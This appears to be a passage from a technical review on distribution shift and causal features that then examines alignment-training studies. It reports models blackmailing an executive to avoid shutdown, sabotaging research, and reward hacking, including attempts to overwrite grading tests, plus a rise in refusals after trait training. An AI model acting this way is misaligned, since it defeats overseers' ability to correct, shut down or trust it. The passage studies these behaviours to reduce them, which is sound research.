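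The ERM network had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a network trained only on southern patients. Moving to southern patients was therefore not a meaningful distribution shift for this task, so the comparison could not show which methods cope with one. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the invariance penalties on these data, performance fell.

The X-ray task did involve a harmful shift. Networks were trained on two US collections and tested on PadChest, which comes from a hospital outside the US. For pneumonia, ERM's AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a network trained on PadChest itself. IRM scored 0.711. The best special method was CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the network's internal features similar across environments. It scored 0.756, but ERM's results had a standard deviation of 0.053 over five repetitions, so the gap between ERM and CORAL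 could easily be chance. When the networks had to predict eight diagnoses at once, ERM did best.

Zhang and colleagues then added a shortcut to the intensive-care data. It was an extra column that copied the outcome but was sometimes wrong. The copy matched the outcome more often in some training regions than in others, and only 10% of the time in the South. These are the AUCs there, where guessing gives 0.5:

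| Average match in training | ERM | IRM | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

The special methods had a clear advantage only when the shortcut was extremely strong, and even then they did worse than guessing. A network that never saw the extra column scored 0.879. In the hardest case, choosing the settings on another group of patients, for whom the column was uninformative, raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, a much larger gain than any special method achieved without such data.

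A second experiment left out some patients so that sex predicted death. In the training data from the Midwest, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died. In the South, the figures were 10% and 50%. No special method consistently beat ERM, and adding the patient's sex as an input lowered ERM's AUC in the South from 0.766 to 0.652.

The clinical results agree with those from WILDS, another benchmark of the time, which covers seven real datasets including satellite images, tumour slides and product reviews. Zhang and colleagues report that the WILDS creators tested IRM and a version of CORAL, and that neither improved on ERM on any of the seven.

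### Causal features in sixteen tasks

IRM's poor results on these benchmarks could mean either that causal features do not help under natural shifts or that IRM does not find them, and the benchmarks cannot show which. It is hard to check which features a network has found in an image. Tabular data make this easier because each column has a name, such as "age" or "education", and a person can judge whether it influences the outcome.

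Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took advantage of this. They collected 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, mostly from TableShift, a benchmark of distribution shifts in tabular data. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features of each task into overlapping groups:

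- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that may influence the outcome or that both influence it and respond to it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

In the diabetes task, for example, a model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are groups defined by race. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attacks and strokes are anti-causal. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes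 to get insured.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each group of features, including boosted decision trees (small trees added in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones), several neural networks, and methods designed for robustness. They chose the settings using data from the training environments and kept the models with the best combinations of accuracy in the familiar and new environments. The main results are based on about 42,000 trained models.

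In all 16 tasks, predictors that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the familiar and the new environments. Those that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used the causal features came last. Accuracy in the new environment differed between the groups of features by only about one percentage point in the diabetes task, but by closer to 20 points in the income task.

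Nastl and Hardt found no sign that causal predictors lose less accuracy in a new environment, even if they start lower. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones. Causal features had the smaller gap only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Such a model can have a small gap without having learned anything. If 90% of patients survive in the training hospitals and 91% in the new one, predicting survival every time gives a gap of +1 point.

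In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment. This was the most surprising result, because a model trained on the anti-causal features alone was no better than a constant guess in the familiar environment and, in two tasks, did extremely badly in the new one. A symptom may be a weak predictor on its own but still help to distinguish between people of the same age and education.

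Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that look for causal or invariant features automatically. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to test them, neither IRM nor any of four related methods improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery did not help either. The PC algorithm identified causes of the outcome in only 4 of the 14 tasks where it was tried. For unemployment, the causes it identified included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

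Some features were bound to be sorted into the wrong group, so the researchers checked whether moving single features between groups would change the conclusion. They also trained models on 500 random subsets of features per task. The one exception was ASSISTments, a task in which models predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the feature that recorded the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new environment. That feature is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not favour causal predictors.

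The study compares feature sets of very different sizes. In the hospital mortality task, it compares 5 causal features with a set of 7,491, so the causal predictor has much less information as well as a different kind of information. In seven of the tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. The results are useful for deciding which columns to use, but less informative about whether causal relationships are more stable than others, because testing that would require a comparison with non-causal sets of the same size.

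Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the minimax result for causal predictors, but they question how often its assumptions hold. Causal effects can differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. For data like these, they recommend training the best possible model on all the available features.

They also offer a tentative explanation of why this works. They observe that if the environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all, which is true when the weights depend only on the inputs. The environments in Colored MNIST contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, but the best classifier changes between them. Adding features can make it more likely that one classifier is best in every environment, since a difference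 between two states may disappear once the model accounts for age, occupation and income together.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues argue that the experiment did not meet the conditions under which theory favours causal predictors. They cite Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal, and both had large shifts. In a task about public health insurance, age and difficulties with sight or memory were also labelled causal and had large shifts. Many features outside the causal groups hardly shifted.

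A model with all the features could therefore use many stable predictors that the causal model lacked. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or hidden confounders distorted the relations. They add that a predictor that is unstable in principle can still be stable across the few environments in a study. A noisy record of a true cause may also predict less well than a precise record of an effect.

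This account is plausible, but the plots are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Machlanski and colleagues show plots for only three tasks, which they chose because the causal predictors did especially badly there. Also, a single feature's relation to the outcome can change even if the causal mechanism does not. Suppose a benefit goes to everyone who is over 65 and has a low income. If half of the people over 65 have low incomes in one state and a fifth do in another, then 50% of them receive the benefit in the first state and 20% in the second, under the same rule. A model that used both age and income would be right in either state, but a plot for age alone would show a large shift.

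The argument also does little to change the practical advice. A developer can't draw these plots for a new environment before collecting labels there. Comparing the training environments can reveal some unstable features, but IRM and related methods already do this, and they did not help in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use them. The stable non-causal features are a good reason to keep all the columns, unless a developer has other grounds to expect a feature to fail.

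### Hidden confounders that shift

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific explanation, attributing the results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For example, each US state has its own economic policies, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the data do not record those policies, the relation between income and food stamps will vary between states, and a model that relies on causes alone will have no stable rule to learn.

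Their main illustration is a case of Simpson's paradox, as in Xun's experiments, but here the hidden confounder U differs between environments. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this affects a model that predicts Y from X. Let

- X = 2U + variation between individuals
- Y = X − 3U

and let U be 0, 2 and 4 in three training environments. Within each one, Y rises by 1 for every unit of X. But the average X is 0, 4 and 8, while the average Y is 0, −2 and −4. If the individual variation has variance 1, a linear model trained on the pooled data learns a slope of about −0.37, which has the wrong sign.

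Now give the model the average X of each environment as a second feature. It can learn the exact rule

Y = X − 1.5 × (average X)

because the average reveals U. In a new environment with U = 6, the average X is 12 and the rule correctly gives an average Y of −6. In their own version, Reddy and colleagues used several such summaries of X, and the model recovered the right direction. IRM did not, and neither did two other methods designed for robustness. An extra feature that U influences helped further, since it served as a proxy for the missing variable. This offers a reason why non-causal columns might help in real data.

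The remedy requires two things that the usual benchmarks do not provide: unlabelled data from the new environment, to calculate the average, and a relation between the average and U that stays the same there. If a proxy for a hidden confounder becomes unreliable, a model that depends on it may do worse than one that does not use it.

#### The theorem

Reddy and colleagues support this account with a theorem about mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount that knowing A tells us about B, and I(A; B | C) is the amount it adds once we know C. Let E be the environment, φ(X) the features that a model extracts from its inputs, and Ŷ its prediction. If U influences both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the theorem gives

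I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right measures how informative the features are within each environment. The second measures the information about Y that the features contain but the prediction does not. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a good predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment, and that invariant ones are not enough.

The theorem does not hold in general. Without any assumption about U, the right-hand side has two more terms:

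I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ(X))

The proof removes them with two inequalities, one that this difference is at least zero and the other, in effect, that it is at most zero. A causal graph with these arrows guarantees neither. Suppose two environments are equally common, with U = 0 in one and U = 1 in the other, and let X = U and Y = X × U. Then X always equals Y, so the prediction Ŷ = X carries one bit of information about Y. But X never varies within an environment, so the first term of the theorem is zero and the formula gives 0 instead of 1. A little random noise in X and Y would change these numbers only slightly.

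Mutual information is also an odd measure of success under a shift. A classifier that gets every yes-or-no question wrong has the same mutual information with the answers as one that gets every question right. A model that relies on a shortcut can get every question wrong if the shift reverses the shortcut's correlation with the answers.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues repeat the formula in the slides for their ICLR 2026 presentation, titled *When Shifts Happen*. The abstract on the conference site, under the paper's original title *When Shift Happens*, also keeps the claim that generalisation requires learning environment-specific relationships. The Simpson's paradox example supports a weaker claim, that learning these relationships can help when a hidden confounder shifts.

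#### The tests on real data

To look for hidden confounding, Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in eight of the TableShift tasks and found all four in every task. They estimated changes in the relation between inputs and outcome as I(Y; E | X). Seven of these eight estimates can't be right, because they are close to 2 and the measure cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome. Even accurate estimates would not show that hidden confounding caused the changes. If two states have different rules for food stamps, the relation between inputs and outcome will differ even if no hidden variable influences both.

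They also compared the groups of features that Nastl and Hardt defined. The table gives average accuracy in the new environments. XGBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees, group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest error, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
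| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the benefit came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest helped two methods and slightly hurt the other three. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so they are a poor guide to how well each method could do with tuning. Still, they suggest that the strictly causal sets did worse mainly because they left out too many probable causes.

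In a companion paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Reddy, Verma and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for XGBoost's lead. They argue that boosting finds unlabelled groups within the data that behave like stable environments, then predicts as well as it can within each group. If so, a developer can get some of the benefit of environment-specific learning from a standard method. The hidden-confounder account therefore supports using many features, and adds a reason to collect more that might reflect what the data don't record.

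### Would these benchmarks expose a shortcut?

The most serious challenge to the advice concerns the benchmarks. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If shortcuts did much harm, some models should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that ERM often wins because the test data do not include the harmful shifts that the benchmarks are supposed to evaluate.

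In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen says that in a suitable test, the correlation between the non-causal features and the label should reverse in the new environment, or at least become much noisier. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive relation between accuracy in familiar environments and accuracy in new ones.

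Colored MNIST illustrates the condition. If colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in the test environment, a model that uses only colour would be more accurate than one that uses only shape, as it is in training, and the benchmark would seem to show that shortcuts are harmless. The shape model is more accurate only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time.

The choice of training environments also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the standard methods still did far worse in their worst environment than in a typical one. When it agreed 20% of the time, most of this gap disappeared, because shape became the better predictor in training. With the usual test environment held out, colour agrees with the label in 80%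 of the pooled training data in the first case and about 63% in the second, while shape agrees in 75%. Adding a single environment with the opposite correlation can therefore lead ERM to learn shape without a special method.

If the benchmarks rarely contain reversals, Nastl and Hardt's results apply only to the kinds of shift in their 16 tasks. They partly accept this, calling for new benchmark datasets and mentioning promising results for causal methods on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with a spurious correlation. They also argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real data where those methods succeed.

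Choosing only benchmarks where shortcuts fail risks circularity, because such benchmarks can't show how often shortcuts fail in practice. Better benchmarks also wouldn't necessarily favour the existing methods. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues created exactly the kind of reversal that Salaudeen asks for, and the special methods still scored far below a model without the shortcut. The reversal did change the value of an extra feature, since adding the patient's sex lowered ERM's AUC by 0.11. The advice to use every column is therefore risky when there is reason to think a particular correlation could reverse, for instance because it depends on how one hospital admits its patients.

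Average scores can also hide reversals that are already in the test data. If a shortcut raises accuracy by 4 points on 900 test cases and lowers it by 30 points on the other 100, overall accuracy still rises by 0.6 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search for such cases in widely used benchmarks. They found groups of test examples for which accuracy on the line no longer held. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but these groups were semantically coherent, meaning that their examples had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This gives developers a reason to check accuracy on meaningful subgroups even if the average in a new environment looks good.

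In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik and colleagues compared question-answering language models' scores on supposedly new datasets with their results on direct tests for known shortcuts. The datasets varied widely in how well their scores reflected a model's reliance on those shortcuts, and some were worse guides than an ordinary test on familiar data. Part of the reason is that the same shortcuts worked in both the training data and the new data, as DeGrave and colleagues had warned could happen with chest X-rays.

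## Alignment training that teaches language models reasons

Shortcuts can also undermine alignment training, which aims to make a language model act as its developers intend, for example by being honest and refusing to cause harm. The training can cover only a limited set of situations, and the model may learn the intended behaviour only for similar ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

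Similarly, a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests may learn only to turn down a certain kind of message. If it is then given the ability to send emails, it may send a harmful one to reach a goal. Explaining the principle behind the refusals could help, much as explanations led the odd-one-out agents to follow one of several confounded features.

### Tests that tempt the model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that models from across the industry sometimes caused serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that someone called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

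In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. Their main measure is the average rate of misaligned behaviour in three "honeypots", scenarios where the model has an unethical way to reach its goal. These involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They also used an automated audit to look for a wider range of misbehaviour. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither could have read about them in that text.

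Nearly all the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. In one of their tests that fits this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

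### Refusals with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations very similar to the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new honeypots (scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave), such as a chance to sabotage a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had resisted the temptation, but misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

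Next they changed how the model wrote the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). They removed this instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. As before, they kept only transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced misaligned behaviour to about 3%.

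| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of training set (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written under the instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two of the training transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damage to ships learns that staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It briefly rejects the idea, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity and might have unpredictable effects. In the other, written under the instruction, an AI has the chance to falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, objects that the company is comparing it unfairly with other systems, and looks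 for a proper channel for complaints. Both responses give reasons, but the second gives far more. In all these datasets, the reasons are part of the visible response, because Kutasov and colleagues turned off the separate reasoning that the model can do before it answers.

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Training on imitations of a test may fix only what the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the automated audit, so they built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

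In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for an electricity grid asks about automated defences against cyberattacks. A person has to approve any defensive action that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The architect wants to know how far to raise the threshold. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision requires knowledge of this particular grid and should involve the people responsible for it. It suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, allowing faster action where the effects are easy to reverse, and speeding up the approval process.

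Training on three million tokens of such conversations improved behaviour on the honeypots as much as training on the honeypot set, which was 28 times larger. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the synthetic honeypots, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with a single starting model is better evidence.

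The advice is very different from the tests in format, since the AI uses no tools and has nothing at stake, but it is closer in substance. To generate the dataset, Kutasov and colleagues first gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They asked it which principles were relevant in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think, behave and set priorities. In both the grid example and the blackmail scenario, the central question is whether to respect human control when it gets in the way of a goal. The experiment therefore shows that a principle can carry over from advice to action, but the researchers had picked that principle with the tests in mind.

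### Reasons or better responses?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their ablations complicate this. Each advice conversation went through several drafts, and the ablations left out one drafting step at a time. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised misaligned behaviour from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out the last step, in which Claude compared the response with the constitution and rewrote it, raised the rate to 19%.

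That is only three points better than no extra training. The responses without the rewrite were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained plenty of reasons. Including reasons therefore seems to have done little by itself. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the tone, and the ablation doesn't separate these effects.

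The honeypot comparison is cleaner, because the AI made the right decision in both sets of transcripts. Cutting all the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But there is another possible explanation, which is that the ordinary refusals had little to teach. They seem to have come from the same model that then trained on them. If that model already declined 78% of the training honeypots, as it did in the tests, then keeping only its refusals changes the distribution of its responses by

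log₂(1 / 0.78) ≈ 0.36 bits per transcript

This is a very weak signal for a transcript of about 3,000 tokens. The added instruction changed the wording throughout, so each transcript differed much more from what the model would have written without it. Training on these transcripts taught the model to respond as if the instruction were always there, which could reduce blackmail whether or not the responses explained anything.

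Another observation in *Teaching Claude Why* fits this explanation. One instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on highly aligned responses reduces misaligned behaviour more when this instruction is left in before the response than when it is removed. The response gives the same reasons in either case, but the good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction, so the model has more to learn from it.

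The source of the training text could also matter. Engels and Nanda found that a tendency to blackmail could pass from one model to another through filtered data, and they list several possible mechanisms. One is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text written by another model with the same starting weights, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. This might explain why refusals written by a model that sometimes blackmails helped so little. It can't be the full explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the successful advice dataset.

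A direct test would keep the decisions and the quality of the writing fixed and change only the reasons, for instance by removing them or swapping them between scenarios. Ludan and colleagues shuffled rationales in experiments with GPT-3, and most of the benefit disappeared. Without such a control, the experiments support only the conclusion that careful responses which discuss the relevant principles make better training data than bare refusals.

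The model's behaviour after training is consistent with it having learned a principle. Before the advice training, models that chose blackmail also gave reasons. One called it an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests. After the training, a model considered five options, rejected blackmail as coercion for its own benefit, and accepted the shutdown because the company's leaders had the authority to order it. But earlier experiments with hints showed that written reasoning can be a rationalisation, so the better argument may not be what changed the decision.

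### Documents and stories

If the problem comes from what the model learned in pretraining, training it on more text of the same kind might correct it. Synthetic document fine-tuning takes a base model, which has only been pretrained, and trains it further on documents written by another model. Kutasov and colleagues generated imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss Claude's constitution, as well as stories about AI systems that behave well. After training each model on these documents, they fine-tuned it on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation.

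Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. A story can include a character's thoughts, so it can show why the character acts as well as what it does. For one set of about 12,000 stories, the researchers wanted characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, dealt calmly with self-criticism and stayed composed in arguments. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

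The best combination of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because those averaged three tests and began with the finished Claude Sonnet 4, while these measured only blackmail, in models with little alignment training. The two reductions are therefore hard to compare, but the documents clearly required more text. One collection of over 300 million tokens, which included some stories, reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew.

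The researchers tested whether format mattered by turning some of the documents into chats in which a user asked about Claude's values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and fabricated less about it than models trained on the chats. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely worked better than those that simply described Claude as following it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that discussion lets the model explore the details, although these documents were also more varied.

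Kutasov and colleagues report that models that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less often, which is evidence against the possibility that models memorise the constitution without acting on it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve all three scores separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. That gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully applying it to itself.

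Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure why the stories work. Any stories about kind and ethical AI might have been enough, even without the inner monologue.

### Descriptions can push behaviour either way

An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows that documents can change a model's behaviour without arguing that the behaviour is good. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. They generated two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one describing it as often hacking its rewards and the other as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking without including an example of it.

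The researchers then gave the models tasks with some incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. These are the rates of reward hacking for the two most capable models:

| Model | No documents | Documents: Claude hacks rewards | Documents: Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in a series of internal models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

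The effect was less consistent in other models. One did not cheat more after the first set of documents, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second.

Describing what Claude tends to do was therefore enough to make a model somewhat more likely to do it. The constitution documents may work partly by describing a character for the model to imitate, and not only through the reasons they contain. The technique's safety also depends on what the documents say. In the largest model, even the set in which Claude never cheats increased reasoning about how to maximise reward, from 0.5% to 2.2% of responses. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of those documents included the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. The model seems to have learned to reason about reward along with the good behaviour, so teaching a bad reason for good behaviour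 can have side effects.

### Later training and more varied practice

Developers usually train a model further after training it on such documents, and in experiments by Hu and colleagues this partly undid the documents' effects. Realistic further training removed the most serious effect, attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, and weakened the others. Supervised training on example conversations removed more of the effects than reinforcement learning did. But a suppressed tendency could return. When models were later trained in a toy environment that rewarded cheating, those first trained on documents about a cheating Claude showed much more reward-seeking than the others.

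Kutasov and colleagues got a more encouraging result with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three were also trained on the constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents started out better behaved and stayed ahead. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding, because the reinforcement learning encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

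A further experiment improved generalisation without adding any reasons. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary training chats in which a user makes a harmful request, leaving the user's message unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. If harmlessness training sometimes includes tools, the model may be less likely to treat their presence as a sign that the training doesn't apply. Data augmentation for images works in a similar way.

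Anthropic did all this work on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and used its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say replication by other developers is still needed.

### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI published a different approach a month later in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for showing good traits in realistic conversations. The fifteen traits included truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and corrigibility (remaining open to correction and shutdown). For each trait, a language model generated test conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and criteria for judging the responses.

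In one conversation, a user is about to publish a blog post on turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The user can't find a clinical trial the model cited earlier and asks whether it exists. Under the criteria, a response scores well if it clearly retracts the claim, invents no new citations and offers only claims the user can check.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix for reinforcement learning. A baseline model was trained on the standard mix alone, using the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model had an average trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The more important comparison used 53 other evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking and medical safety. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and significantly worse on three,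 and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

| Domains in the added conversations | What the training rewarded | Evaluations with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | Good traits | 30 of 53 |
| Health only | Good traits | 14 of 19, none about health |
| All twelve | General helpfulness | 0 of 10 |
| All twelve | Good traits | 7 of the same 10 |

The health-only experiment is the clearest case of generalisation beyond the training data. Training only on conversations about health raised the score for avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained without health and science data still improved on health evaluations.

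Part of the overall gain came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on cases where neither refused, the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and it was below 0.02 for scheming, deceptive reasoning and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. On evaluations drawn from real user traffic, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests, the average gain was 3.6 points with refusals included. The improvement looks real and broad, though smaller than the headline figures.

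Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the model back towards bad behaviour. A prompt telling it to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trait-trained model than to a model that had received no reinforcement learning, especially outside health. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore have offered similar protection against the fine-tuning.

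OpenAI did not release its training conversations, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, wrote their own and tried to reproduce the main results on open models. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, which improved on alignment benchmarks and on traits in domains it had not trained on, and became harder to steer with harmful prompts. The results were much weaker with Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one of the three that OpenAI developed, so the method may depend on how OpenAI trains its models.

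### Good behaviour without being told why

OpenAI's method involves explanations only indirectly. The criteria state what makes a response good, but only the grader reads them, and the model being trained receives a score. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) note in a blog post accompanying the paper that the model also did not first train on documents about good behaviour. Training for some of the traits does reward explaining. "Metacognitive transparency", for example, means making assumptions and uncertainty visible to the user. No experiment left this trait out of training, so its contribution is unknown.

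The control that rewarded general helpfulness used the same conversations and produced no significant improvement, so exposure to difficult situations was not enough. The result depended on the choice of reward, just as the odd-one-out agents' results depended on the explanations.

In Anthropic's work, Kutasov and colleagues mention that they also used their honeypot and advice prompts for reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and saw similar effects. Models therefore probably do not need written reasons to imitate, although a suitable reward may itself favour responses that reason well.

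Jagadeesh and colleagues offer an explanation that could account for both companies' results. Earlier studies found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. One theory is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects among them. A model that learns to write insecure code may shift towards a character that would do other harmful things too. On this view, training a model on thoughtful advice, training it on stories about a decent AI and rewarding it for admitting mistakes all favour the same sort of character.

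There is some statistical evidence that models that behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations, a single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% for randomly shuffled scores. However, the average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, so a model that does well on one can still do badly on another.
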